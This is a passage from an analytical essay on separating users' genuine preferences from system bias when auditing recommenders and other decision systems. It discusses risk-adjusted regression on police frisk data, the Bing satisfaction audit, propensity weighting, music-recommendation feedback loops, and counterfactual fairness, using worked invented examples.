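Ayres calls this included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give another example, redlining, in which American lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination. On a job board, controlling for past clicks can hide discrimination in the same way, since those clicks partly reflect whom the board showed the ad.

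Matching on many variables increases this danger. Wang and colleagues look for pairs so similar that an algorithm cannot predict which person belongs to which group. To find such pairs, the auditor has to match on anything that differs between the groups, and the treatment under investigation may have caused some of those differences.

Leaving out a real preference causes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias, which makes a fair system look biased. An auditor who knew nothing about users' interests would blame a flawless job board for its entire 20-point gap. Measuring interest badly is nearly as harmful. Suppose the auditor asks all 2,000 users whether they want the job, and one in five answers wrongly, whatever their sex or true interest. The survey then records 440 men as interested, of whom 320 really are, and 320 women, of whom 160 are. Since a flawless board shows the ad to all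 the truly interested users and nobody else, the auditor finds that it reached 73% of the "interested" men and 50% of the "interested" women. The decomposition would attribute 13 or 15 of the 20 points to treatment, depending on the order, when the correct figure is zero.

The survey was equally inaccurate for both sexes, but its errors don't cancel out because fewer women are interested. A woman recorded as interested is therefore more likely than a man recorded the same way to have been misclassified. Any noisy measure of a preference that differs between groups will tend to leave a false gap.

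Adjustment can also create an association. This happens when the analyst holds constant a variable that two others both influence, which causal analysts call a collider. Choice of department at Berkeley may be an example. Suppose men and women are equally well prepared overall, but women apply to a male-dominated department only if they are unusually strong. Sex and preparation then both influence who applies, so the women who apply will be better prepared than the men who do.

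An invented example shows how a comparison within a department can hide discrimination. A department receives 100 applications from each sex. Half the men and 80 of the women are strong candidates. The committee admits 80% of strong men and 40% of ordinary men, but only 70% of strong women and 20% of ordinary women. It therefore admits 60 men and 60 women, and the comparison finds no difference even though the committee held women to a higher standard. The real committees may not have done this. Department A's higher admission rate for women could reflect favouritism or exceptionally strong applications from the 108 women who applied, and admission rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

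The same problem can arise when an auditor studies only a platform's active users. If a job board serves women badly, the women who stay may be the ones keenest to find work. Women will then seem keener than men, even if both groups were equally keen at first.

### Adjusting for risk

Adding variables therefore reduces one error but may introduce another. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to get around the first two problems. It uses every recorded variable, but only to predict the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on.

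They tried it on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by the New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who stops someone may also frisk that person, meaning pat down their outer clothing, on a suspicion that they are carrying a weapon. Jung and colleagues began by estimating each person's risk,

μ = P(weapon found if frisked | everything recorded, including race).

They built the estimate from people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009 and applied it to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. They then compared how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same risk, using the regression

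log odds of a frisk = θ_group + *g*(μ).

Here *g* is a flexible function of risk, and θ is the racial difference that risk doesn't justify. Finally, they asked how much a factor missing from the records could change the answer.

The table shows the odds of a frisk for stopped Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white ones, under each kind of adjustment.

| What the analysis controls for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
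|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for every recorded variable makes the disparity look small, partly because the police forms include items like "furtive movements". Officers noted these at different rates for different races, but they hardly predict whether someone has a weapon. Including them in an ordinary regression still shrinks the disparity, while in a risk-adjusted regression they count only as far as they help to predict weapons. Controlling for risk makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures because an estimated 2.7% of stopped white pedestrians carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black pedestrians and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic pedestrians.

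The two regressions also measure different things. Jung and colleagues created artificial data in which the chance of a frisk did not depend directly on race. When they controlled for everything, they found almost no effect of race, which was correct. But compared with equally risky white pedestrians, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked, because the criteria for frisking poorly matched the actual risk.

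The method works only if the decision has a clear, measurable aim and somebody recorded whether it was achieved. People with the same records must also be equally risky whether or not officers frisked them, because nobody knows what a frisk would have found on those who weren't frisked. This assumption could easily fail, for example if officers frisked people for suspicious answers that they didn't record on the form. Jung and colleagues therefore recalculated the disparities supposing that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. A later version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, replaces this check with bounds that depend on a single number, the average gap between true and estimated risk.

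People must also agree that only risk should matter. If finding a weapon near a school is worth more than finding one elsewhere, the analyst has to control for location too, which can reintroduce included-variable bias.

Even when all these conditions hold, someone has to decide how to average the comparisons. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black ones, but the reverse was true among high-risk pedestrians. Which group the police treated worse overall therefore depends on how much weight each risk level gets. This resembles the order problem on the job board, and better data would not remove it. The method also doesn't address how people came to be in the data. It covers only people officers had already stopped, and the lower weapon rates among Black and Hispanic pedestrians are some evidence that officers stopped them on weaker grounds.

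On a job board, the equivalent of finding a weapon would be finding that a person who sees the ad wants the job. In the invented example, where interest is known, men's odds of seeing the ad are about twice those of equally interested women. A real board would have to estimate interest from records of whether the people it showed the ad to wanted the job. Clicks are the usual substitute, but they also depend on where the ad stood on the page, so a risk score built from them could bring back the bias it was meant to remove.

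## Do clicks and other usage data show what people want?

Adjusting for preferences requires measuring them, and most platforms do this with usage logs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that a recommender predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences. On the invented job board, even a survey with equally frequent errors for both sexes created a false gap. Usage data can be more misleading, because their errors often differ between groups.

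### What a satisfied searcher does

A search company can't ask millions of people whether they found what they wanted, so it infers satisfaction from behaviour. Suppose a young man needs 20 seconds to see that a page is useless and his grandmother needs 35. If the company counts every visit longer than 30 seconds as a success, it will correctly record his search as a failure but wrongly record hers as a success.

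In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues tried to allow for such effects when they audited Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They took 32 million search impressions (views of a results page) from two weeks of Bing's internal logs in February 2016. The 4 million users had stated their age and gender when they registered. The researchers also predicted both from each person's searches, and dropped anyone whose prediction didn't match what they had stated. This removed false entries, but probably also some people who search unlike others of their age or gender.

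They compared the groups on four metrics:

| Metric | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Graded utility | A four-level estimate of satisfaction, from the outcome of the search and the effort it took | It depends partly on time spent reading |
| Reformulation rate | How often users follow a query with a reworded one | Some people may reword out of habit |
| Page click count | Clicks on the results page | Many clicks can mean a long hunt |
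| Successful click count | Clicks followed by more than 30 seconds on the page | Slow readers stay longer |

Men and women scored about the same on all four, while older users did better than younger ones on each, by quite large margins. But older and younger people searched for different things. Navigational searches, in which someone is looking for a particular website, were more common among older users (30%) than younger ones (13%). Younger users made more of the rare queries that are hard for search engines to handle.

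Mehrotra and colleagues first used strict matching to compare similar searches across groups. They kept only navigational queries that every group had made at least ten times, and only impressions with the same first eight results. They also required users to have ended on the same result, as a sign that they wanted the same thing. This left 1.2 million impressions, under 4% of the total. The differences between age groups became much smaller, and men and women still scored alike. Mehrotra and colleagues inferred that the raw age trend was unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction.

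That inference may be too strong. The matched searches were mostly popular and easy, and each had to end with a click that lasted more than 30 seconds. This excluded every search in which the user gave up, so the comparison could not show whether younger people gave up more often. Controlling for success when trying to measure it is another case of included-variable bias.

A multilevel model avoided this restriction. Mehrotra and colleagues fitted it to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions, with the form

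expected metric = *f*⁻¹(α + β × difficulty of the query).

Here *f*⁻¹ keeps the prediction within the metric's possible range. The model has a separate α and β for each combination of age, gender and topic, and it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the general pattern so that a few odd searches don't dominate them. To measure difficulty, Mehrotra and colleagues ranked the queries within each group and averaged the ranks, so that slow reading in one group wouldn't make its queries look easy. Gender again made little difference. Older users still did slightly better on all four metrics, and for successful clicks their advantage was larger on difficult queries. But the model doesn't account for people wanting different things from the same query. Someone searching for "retirement planning" at 25 probably needs different pages from someone searching for it at 60.

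In their last analysis, Mehrotra and colleagues compared pairs of searches instead of estimating each group's satisfaction. The two searches in a pair used the same query but came from users in different groups. They labelled one user as more satisfied only if the difference in behaviour was at least 2.5 times what group habits could explain, as estimated by the multilevel model. Across 2.7 billion pairs, the older user was slightly more likely to be labelled more satisfied, but the odds were close to even for every pairing of age groups.

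A small age difference remained, but Mehrotra and colleagues did not conclude that younger users were less satisfied. They had found a similar difference at a rival search engine, using click counts from a 2011 consumer panel. Because the two companies had developed their engines independently, the researchers thought the most likely cause was some unmeasured difference between younger and older users, such as reading speed.

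Reading speed can't be the whole explanation, because older users also reworded fewer queries, and that metric doesn't depend on time. The similar result at the rival doesn't rule out a fault that both engines shared. In the Bing sample, 86% of users were 35 or older. If the rival's users were similar, both engines had far more data to learn from on how older people behave. The audit is good evidence against a large gap in satisfaction on common searches, but it doesn't show what the small gap means.

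### Clicks that could not happen

Unlike people who search, who at least choose their own queries, users of a recommender can click only on what it shows them. This causes the exposure bias described earlier. According to *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), the usual remedy is inverse-propensity weighting. Propensity is the chance that a person would see an item, and the method gives more weight to clicks on items with a lower propensity.

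The derivation is short. Let *L* be 1 if a person would click on the item on seeing it, and 0 otherwise. Let *S* be 1 if the system shows it to her, which happens with probability *e*. A click requires both, so the log contains *C* = *S* × *L*. Dividing by *e* and averaging over the chance of exposure gives

average of *C*/*e* = *L* × P(*S* = 1)/*e* = *L* × *e*/*e* = *L*.

Adding up *C*/*e* over a whole group therefore gives, on average, the number of people who would click if everyone saw the item.

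Suppose two groups like an item equally, but the system shows it to one group much more often than the other. Everyone who likes the item clicks on it when they see it, and nobody else does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would like the item | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of seeing it | 60% | 10% |
| Clicks | 180 | 30 |
| Clicks divided by chance of seeing it | 300 | 300 |

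In the raw log, group A appears six times as interested as group B. The weighted figures are correct on average, but each click in group B stands for ten people, so chance affects that group's estimate more. If chance decides separately for each person, the estimate for group A will fall between about 272 and 328 in 95% of cases, while the estimate for group B could easily be anywhere from 200 to 400. Interest is harder to estimate in a group that has seen less of something. An analyst can steady the estimate by capping the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

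The method also needs the true exposure rates, meaning the share of each group that saw the item. A log may record only that the system sent the item to people's screens. If half of those in group B who received the item never scrolled down to it, the group's real exposure rate was 5%, not the recorded 10%. The group would click 15 times, and dividing by 10% would give 150 interested people instead of 300. In the news app that Park studied, most clicks came from outside the logged recommendation list, so exposure rates based on that list alone would be badly wrong.

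Exposure rates must also be above zero. If the system never shows the item to group B, the analyst has no clicks to weight. This problem is common because many recommenders use no randomness. For example, a program that always shows the ten highest-scoring items gives every other item a zero probability of being shown. Gao and colleagues note that the condition becomes harder to meet as the analyst accounts for more characteristics, since every narrow type of user must then have some chance of seeing the item.

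The most demanding condition is that, within each group, exposure is unrelated to liking. Recommenders break this condition by design, because they try to show people things they will like. On the invented job board, 300 interested men and 120 interested women saw the ad and clicked. Overall, 36% of men and 16% of women saw it. Dividing the clicks by those rates gives 833 interested men and 750 interested women, when the real numbers are 400 and 200. The raw clicks overstate the ratio of interested men to interested women, at 2.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, while the "corrected" figures reduce it to about 1.1 to 1. Dividing by the exposure rates for interested people, 75% and 60%, would give the right answer, but an auditor would already have to know who was interested to calculate them.

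A platform's own engineers can do better by weighting each click using the probability their program gave that person of seeing the ad, provided the program included some randomness. Among people with the same probability, chance alone then decides who sees the ad. The engineers could also show a few items entirely at random, although Gao and colleagues point out that this costs the platform money and gives users worse recommendations. Both methods estimate who would click, so they have all the weaknesses of clicks as evidence of satisfaction.

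### Recommendations that become training data

Unequal exposure is more serious when a model learns from clicks it helped produce. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) represent this feedback loop as a causal diagram in which each user starts with true preferences that nobody observes. A user's feedback in each round depends on those preferences, her own history and possibly other people's feedback. From the second round on, her record therefore mixes her initial preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations.

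A small difference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a music service at first plays songs by women and men equally often, and listeners finish 40% of the women's songs and 60% of the men's. The service then sets each group's share of plays equal to its share of finished songs in the previous round. Women's share falls from 50% to 40%, then 31%, then 23%, and after ten updates it is below 2%, even though listeners' tastes haven't changed. If the service divided each group's finished songs by its plays, it would find the same 40% and 60% in every round.

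Real recommenders are more complicated, and they don't always reduce a minority's overall share. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) used data from the music-tracking service Last.fm to test a common form of collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have liked. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists, almost the same as their 25.3% share of past listening. But they were ranked lower. On average, the first woman appeared at about eighth place in the list, while the first man appeared near the top.

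The first woman's average position of eighth may be less of a problem than it sounds. Women were a minority of the artists, so even random lists put the first woman at about fourth place. Listeners' tastes could explain some of the gap between fourth and eighth. If a quarter of listeners played only women and everyone else played only men, perfectly accurate lists would contain 25% women overall, but three-quarters of listeners would never reach one. An average position can't show whether women appear late because tastes cluster in this way or because the program ranks women lower than a listener's taste warrants.

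*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes one way amplification starts. In a test with Spotify playlists, the recommendations over-represented songs that were common in the training data and left out many rare songs entirely. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) simulated an "upside down" world in which listeners strongly preferred female artists, and collaborative filtering exaggerated that preference too. The algorithms had no built-in preference for men and favoured whichever group the data already favoured.

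Other groups of listeners and artists can lose out in similar ways. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, simulated the feedback loop with listeners from many countries. Most of the models they tried reduced the share of local music, and in the long run this most affected listeners in less represented countries such as Finland. Some models kept the average shares of American and local music steady but did not match the balance that listeners in each country had chosen. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) compared the popularity of what people played with that of what seven algorithms recommended to them, and found that most of the algorithms intensified popularity bias for women.

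The same loop can work in the other direction. *Break the Loop* simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, moving every male artist down seven places in each list, assuming that listeners played all of the top ten, and retraining the model each round. Women's share of the recommendations rose nearly two percentage points above their share of past listening. As the rounds went on, the program had to move fewer artists because the model had begun to recommend more women. Ranking accuracy fell by an average of 4.9%. Moving men down 20 places raised women's share by more than six points but reduced accuracy by 15%. Those losses may overstate the harm to listeners, because researchers measure ranking accuracy against logged listening, which earlier exposure had already shaped.

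In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) simulated several kinds of listener to test whether listeners' behaviour or the ranking rule has more effect on women's exposure. Some listeners played everything, some chose at random, and some worked down the list until they lost interest. One version of this last group was 10% more likely to play male artists. Over five rounds, the ranking rule affected women's exposure much more than the type of listener did. Moving the highest-ranked woman to the top of each list increased women's overall exposure more than a well-known fair-ranking algorithm did.

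The title claims more than the simulation can support. The only listeners who favoured men did so by just 10%, and the simulation ran for only five rounds. In the invented music service above, by contrast, listeners were 50% more likely to finish a man's song, and the gap widened with every round. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer themselves suggest testing more heavily biased listeners. Their result does show that a platform can change exposure substantially without waiting for its users to change.

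Evidence from real listeners is thinner. In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020) studied Spotify, where all three worked at the time. Women had a slightly higher share of recommended streams than of "organic" streams, which listeners choose without a recommendation. This conflicts with the idea that recommenders always reduce women's share. The researchers also examined the streams of 200,000 American users. According to Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer's summary, recommending more women to a listener led to a continuing rise in women's share of that listener's organic streams. If so, even organic listening is not a clean measure of taste. But unless the recommendations were assigned at random, a growing interest in women's music could have raised both figures.

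Listeners are unlikely to correct the loop themselves. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), which draws on the accounts of Italian listeners, found that few were aware of gender disparities in what they heard. If listeners don't know what is missing, their usage data can't show that they want it.

### Preferences from before the system

Ideally, an auditor would know what people wanted before the recommender influenced them. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, try to recover this from ordinary feedback. They treat the earlier recommender as a confounder because it affects both which items people see and how they respond. To show the need for a correction, they use a dataset in which people rated items and separately said whether they liked them. Ratings below four counted as negative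 feedback, but people said they liked a large proportion of the items they had rated that low.

Their method trains a model to split the feedback into a part that depends on the user and a part that doesn't, then removes the second part as the old system's influence. This requires the old system's influence to be independent of who the user is, which is in doubt when comparing groups. If an old job board showed an ad less often to women because they were women, its influence depended on the user, and the method could mistake the resulting difference in feedback for a difference in taste.

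Random exposure avoids that assumption but measures people's tastes as they are now. Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, reports on a study in *Nature* that found that switching on the social network X's algorithmic feed moved users' political views to the right, and that switching it off did not move them back. If tastes in music or jobs behave the same way, turning off a platform's recommender today would not restore its users' earlier preferences.

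The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes another experiment on X, in which volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. Those whose feeds no longer contained hostile political posts spent less time on the site and liked fewer posts. An analyst with only the usage data might attribute these drops to less interest in X rather than to the changed feeds.

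Both experiments measure how a feed affects people, which is easier than finding out what they would have wanted without it. Random exposure comes closest to revealing this when the users are new, because the system has not yet influenced them. But other platforms and the society they grew up in have already shaped their tastes.

### Quick clicks and considered choices

A person may also click on things that she wouldn't choose if she stopped to think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this matters for group differences because prejudice influences snap decisions more than slow ones. A model that learns from quick behaviour may reproduce a bias that its users don't want.

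The experimenters tested the idea with 981 Americans, who each chose four films from a list of recommendations. They randomly assigned each recommendation a stranger's name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were about one percentage point more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. Those with five minutes were about three points more likely.

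Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The recommender trained on unhurried choices placed recommendations from a participant's own group about one position higher than the rest, while the one trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 positions higher.

As with the invented dating profiles, ranking can turn a modest difference in preference between groups into a complete separation. Individual choices vary for many reasons unrelated to group, but a prediction averages out most of that variation, so the group difference stands out more.

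A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Hurried participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points and unhurried ones by 0.8, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The recommenders still ranked own-group films higher, by 3.3 positions when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. But a model will rank by an accidental difference in its training data as consistently as by a real one, so the rankings are weak evidence that hurry made these men more biased. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, described a larger version with 3,200 white men, some of them limited to only one minute.

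In a further experiment, all the participants were hurried white men. Those who saw the films in random order favoured their own group by 0.8 points, compared with 4.3 points for those who saw them in a biased recommender's order, largely because people tend to choose from the top of a list. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty because the recommender makes other groups' items harder to find, and users are then less likely to choose the ones they do find.

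Outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues compared two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people report thinking harder about those choices. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. In India, the study compared Hindus with Muslims and found a difference of 1.11 positions in favor of the user's own group. It found no detectable bias in People You May Know in either country.

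These users' stated wishes barely differed by race, so they don't easily explain the News Feed gap. The users didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it, which makes it less likely that they hid a preference for their own group. The evidence that quick behaviour caused the gap is less direct, because it comes from comparing two algorithms that, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, differ in many other ways. The comparison is also uneven, because for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to see them.

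Agan and colleagues also report that people of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of those that News Feed ranked highest, and 59.9% of those that users had recently reacted to or commented on. These figures are weak evidence of a steady climb from considered preference to quick behaviour, because the last comes from only 102 people and the others from 654. The three percentages also may not count the same kinds of post, since the paper's summary data imply that own-race authors wrote about 63% of the personal posts in the first ten places, well above 50.5%. The regression result of 1.19 positions is better evidence.

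If quick behaviour is the problem, a platform could correct for it without collecting data on users' race. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see and training a model to predict which kinds of post get more clicks than those answers would justify. The platform would then adjust how it ranks those posts for everyone. A platform without a survey could compare quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, and look for content where the two differ.

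Either correction requires deciding which behaviour represents the real preference. Agan and colleagues use "preferences" for people's considered choices, but they accept that nobody can know for certain what someone wants. A user may say she wants serious news and then enjoy an evening of celebrity gossip. If the platform relies entirely on her answers, it will treat her enjoyment as an error.

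## What does counterfactual fairness test, and what does it do with preferences?

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Under this test, the best-known causal test of fairness, a platform may not act on preferences that gender or ethnicity helped to form, even if it knows exactly what its users want.

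Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* everything else the system observes about her, *U* the background factors that nobody observes, and *Ŷ* the system's output. The test requires that

P(*Ŷ*_{A←a}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{A←a′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every result *y* and every other value *a*′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets the attribute to *a*′ and lets everything it causes change too. Both sides concern the same actual person, with the characteristics *x* and *a* that she really has. A weaker rule could require only that the attribute have no effect on average. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a system could then discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

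### Computing the answer

The calculation has three steps. The analyst infers the person's background factors from what the system observes about her (abduction), changes her attribute (action), and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the result (prediction).

Suppose a job board accurately scores each user's interest in a warehouse job. In this invented example, being a man adds 10 points:

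interest = *U* for a woman, and interest = *U* + 10 for a man.

Here the background factor *U* covers everything else that affects interest, such as a liking for physical work. The board shows the ad to anyone who scores at least 55. Maria scores 53, so she doesn't see it. Her *U* is 53, and with the same *U* she would have scored 63 as a man and seen the ad. The board therefore fails the test, although it treats equally interested people alike.

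To pass, the board could use the background factor instead, and show the ad to everyone whose *U* is at least 50.

| | Interest | Background factor | Interest if gender were different | Sees the ad if interest decides | Sees the ad if background decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 53 | 53 | 63 | No | Yes |
| Ines | 57 | 57 | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | 57 | 47 | 47 | Yes | No |

Under the second rule, Maria sees the ad and Tom doesn't, even though he wants the job more than she does. Ines also sees it, though she and Tom want the job equally. The scores are accurate, so the board is ignoring part of Tom's interest in the job because his gender contributed to that interest.

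Kusner and colleagues show that the simplest way to pass the test is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect, since changing the attribute leaves them the same. Few of a platform's records qualify, because gender can influence what people search for, click on and buy. The board can still use interest if it removes gender's contribution, as it does when it subtracts 10 points from men's scores, but it then has to know everyone's gender.

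### When taste is only a clue

The strict rule makes more sense when a taste is only a clue to something else. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer notices that drivers of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of a particular ethnic group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it will overcharge that group.

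The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* works this out with the equations

*X* = α*A* + β*U* and *Y* = γ*U*,

where *X* is the preference for red cars, *U* is aggressiveness and *Y* is accidents. A prediction from *X* alone changes when *A* changes. But if the insurer runs an ordinary regression on both *X* and *A*, the prediction is

(γ/β)*X* − (αγ/β)*A* = γ*U*,

which depends only on aggressiveness. Here, counterfactual fairness improves accuracy, and the insurer achieves it by using ethnicity, not by ignoring it.

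A recommender is meant to serve people's tastes, so tastes are more than a clue to something else. The supplement also considers a case where *X* itself affects the outcome, and in that case the same regression fails the test. Whether Maria applies for the warehouse job depends on how interested she is, whatever the source of her interest. To pass the test, a job board has to ignore information that helps predict whether she will apply.

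The earlier job board, with its 400 interested men and 200 interested women, would fail the test even if it showed the ad to exactly those people. If no hidden common cause links gender and interest, between 200 and 400 of the uninterested women would have been interested had they been men. Under the test, each of these women is treated unfairly, although none of them wants the job.

A serious argument supports being this strict. Kusner and colleagues describe a borrower who defaults because a prejudiced employer wouldn't hire him. A bank that predicts defaults accurately will penalize him for the employer's prejudice. A job board that simply follows women's interest in jobs can likewise pass on the effects of an employer's mistreatment of them. But the test removes harmless influences of gender along with unjust ones. Variants of the test try to remove only the unjust ones by allowing some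 causal paths and forbidding others.

The strict rule can also make predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. A model that used all the variables, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. The error was 0.929 for a counterfactually fair model that estimated each student's underlying knowledge, and 0.918 for another that used the part of test scores and earlier grades that race and sex didn't explain. The unrestricted model nearly passed the test for sex, but only because sex barely affected scores or grades in the causal model the researchers fitted.

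### Filtering gender out of a recommender

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, applied the idea to recommendation lists. Let *L* be the list of items a user receives, *Z* her sensitive features and *X* the features that *Z* doesn't affect. Their definition requires that

P(*L*_z | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*) = P(*L*_z′ | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*)

for every list and every other value *z*′.

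Li and colleagues accept that features such as gender may influence both users' behaviour and their preferences, so they try to remove the traces. A recommender typically condenses each user's history into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method trains a filter that alters the embedding and, at the same time, an adversary that tries to guess the user's gender from the altered version. The filter learns to minimise

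recommendation error − λ × the adversary's error.

The number λ determines how much accuracy the filter gives up to mislead the adversary. With a large enough λ, the filter could give everyone the same embedding, which would reveal nothing about gender but be useless for recommending.

Users choose which attributes to protect. One version of the method trains a separate filter for every combination, which means seven filters for gender, age and occupation. The other trains one filter per attribute and averages their outputs.

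Li and colleagues tested the method on a million ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. To see what the filters had missed, they trained new classifiers to predict users' attributes from the filtered embeddings. They scored these classifiers by AUC, which for gender is the chance of correctly identifying the man when given a random man and a random woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one standard recommender, a separate filter reduced the AUC for gender from 0.787 to 0.535. Ranking quality, measured by how high the recommender placed films that users had rated, fell by about 4%, from 0.496 to 0.478. Protecting all three attributes reduced it by about 8%.

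Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024) later got less favourable results when they applied the separate filters to a newer recommender that takes the order of a user's choices into account (*Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*). Filtering out gender reduced ranking quality by 16%, from 0.571 to 0.481, and classifiers could still guess gender with an AUC of 0.637. Their own method did better, with a ranking quality of 0.557 and an AUC of 0.554. They argue that the older filters also destroy legitimate information, because whatever reveals gender may also help reveal age or occupation.

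Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make the older one perform well. But the two teams also got different results for a simpler recommender that both tested on the MovieLens data. After filtering, the AUC for gender was 0.539 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.655 in Zhu and colleagues'. How much gender information a filter removes seems to depend heavily on how engineers set it up.

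Neither test establishes counterfactual fairness. If a classifier can't tell women's embeddings from men's, the two groups look alike overall, but that doesn't show what a particular woman would have watched if she had been a man, or which films the recommender would then have shown her.

Embeddings with no trace of gender also lead to the same mix of recommendations for women and men, which is demographic parity. Li and colleagues chose counterfactual fairness because they consider it more reasonable than equal college admission rates, given that women and men may prefer different subjects. Demographic parity fits poorly with that reasoning because a filter that removes every trace of gender also removes such differences in preference.

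Letting users choose which attributes to protect makes the loss easier to defend, since a woman who protects her gender has asked for recommendations that don't depend on it. But she may only want the recommender to stop assuming that she likes what other women like, and the filter will also discard tastes she does have if they are more common among women.

### Changing only the recorded gender

A common shortcut is to change the gender in someone's profile, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the result changes. Zhang and Kuhn's paired profiles on Chinese job boards were a test of this kind. On the board with the interest scores, the shortcut and the full counterfactual give opposite answers:

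| Rule for showing the ad | Change only the recorded gender | Change gender and everything it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Interest of at least 55 | Passes | Fails |
| Background factor of at least 50 | Fails | Passes |

The interest rule does not use gender, so changing the gender in Maria's profile makes no difference. The background rule subtracts 10 points from men's scores. If the board recorded Maria as a man but left her interest at 53, it would estimate her background factor as 43 and withhold the ad.

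The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* explains why comparing people with the same *X* in different groups *A* differs from computing the full counterfactual. If *X* = *A* + *U*, those people must have different background factors *U*. The full counterfactual changes one person's group while holding that person's *U* fixed.

The shortcut is closer to what an auditor needs to separate preferences from system bias. It tests whether the system treats equally interested people differently, provided the auditor holds interest itself constant and not just past clicks. But a recommender that never receives anyone's gender passes automatically, even if it has inferred gender from behaviour. The recommenders that Li and colleagues tested had done this, since the classifiers could often predict gender from the unfiltered embeddings.

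### Mike or Vincent?

Lawyers face the same choice when they look for a comparator, someone from another group whose treatment shows how the complainant should have fared. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination*, illustrate the choice with a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. Clara, a mother, has published 12 papers and doesn't get tenure. Neither does Mike, who also has 12. Vincent, who has 18, gets it.

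Clara's *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator is Mike, and comparing the two reveals no discrimination. But research on academic careers finds that parenthood sets mothers back more than comparable fathers. If that disadvantage left Clara with six fewer papers, her *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator is Vincent. Alvarez and Ruggieri propose estimating the profile Clara would have had as a man, and then finding a real man who resembles it. Her claim would depend heavily on that estimate. If the disadvantage were estimated at only two papers, her comparator would be a man with 14, who might not have got tenure.

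The argument for Vincent draws on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that it is a mistake to imagine two identical people who differ only in race, because race affects people's opportunities and how others interpret their achievements. (Whether it makes sense to imagine changing someone's race or sex at all is a separate dispute.) Alvarez and Ruggieri recommend the adjusted comparator for cases about algorithms, but accept that the choice depends on the comparison's purpose and that the unadjusted one may be less controversial.

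The adjusted comparator is easier to defend for Clara than for Maria. Clara wants tenure, and motherhood made tenure harder for her to earn. Gender changed how much Maria wants the warehouse job, so comparing her with a man who scores 63 would entitle her to an ad she has less use for. The cases are more alike if something unjust lowered Maria's interest.

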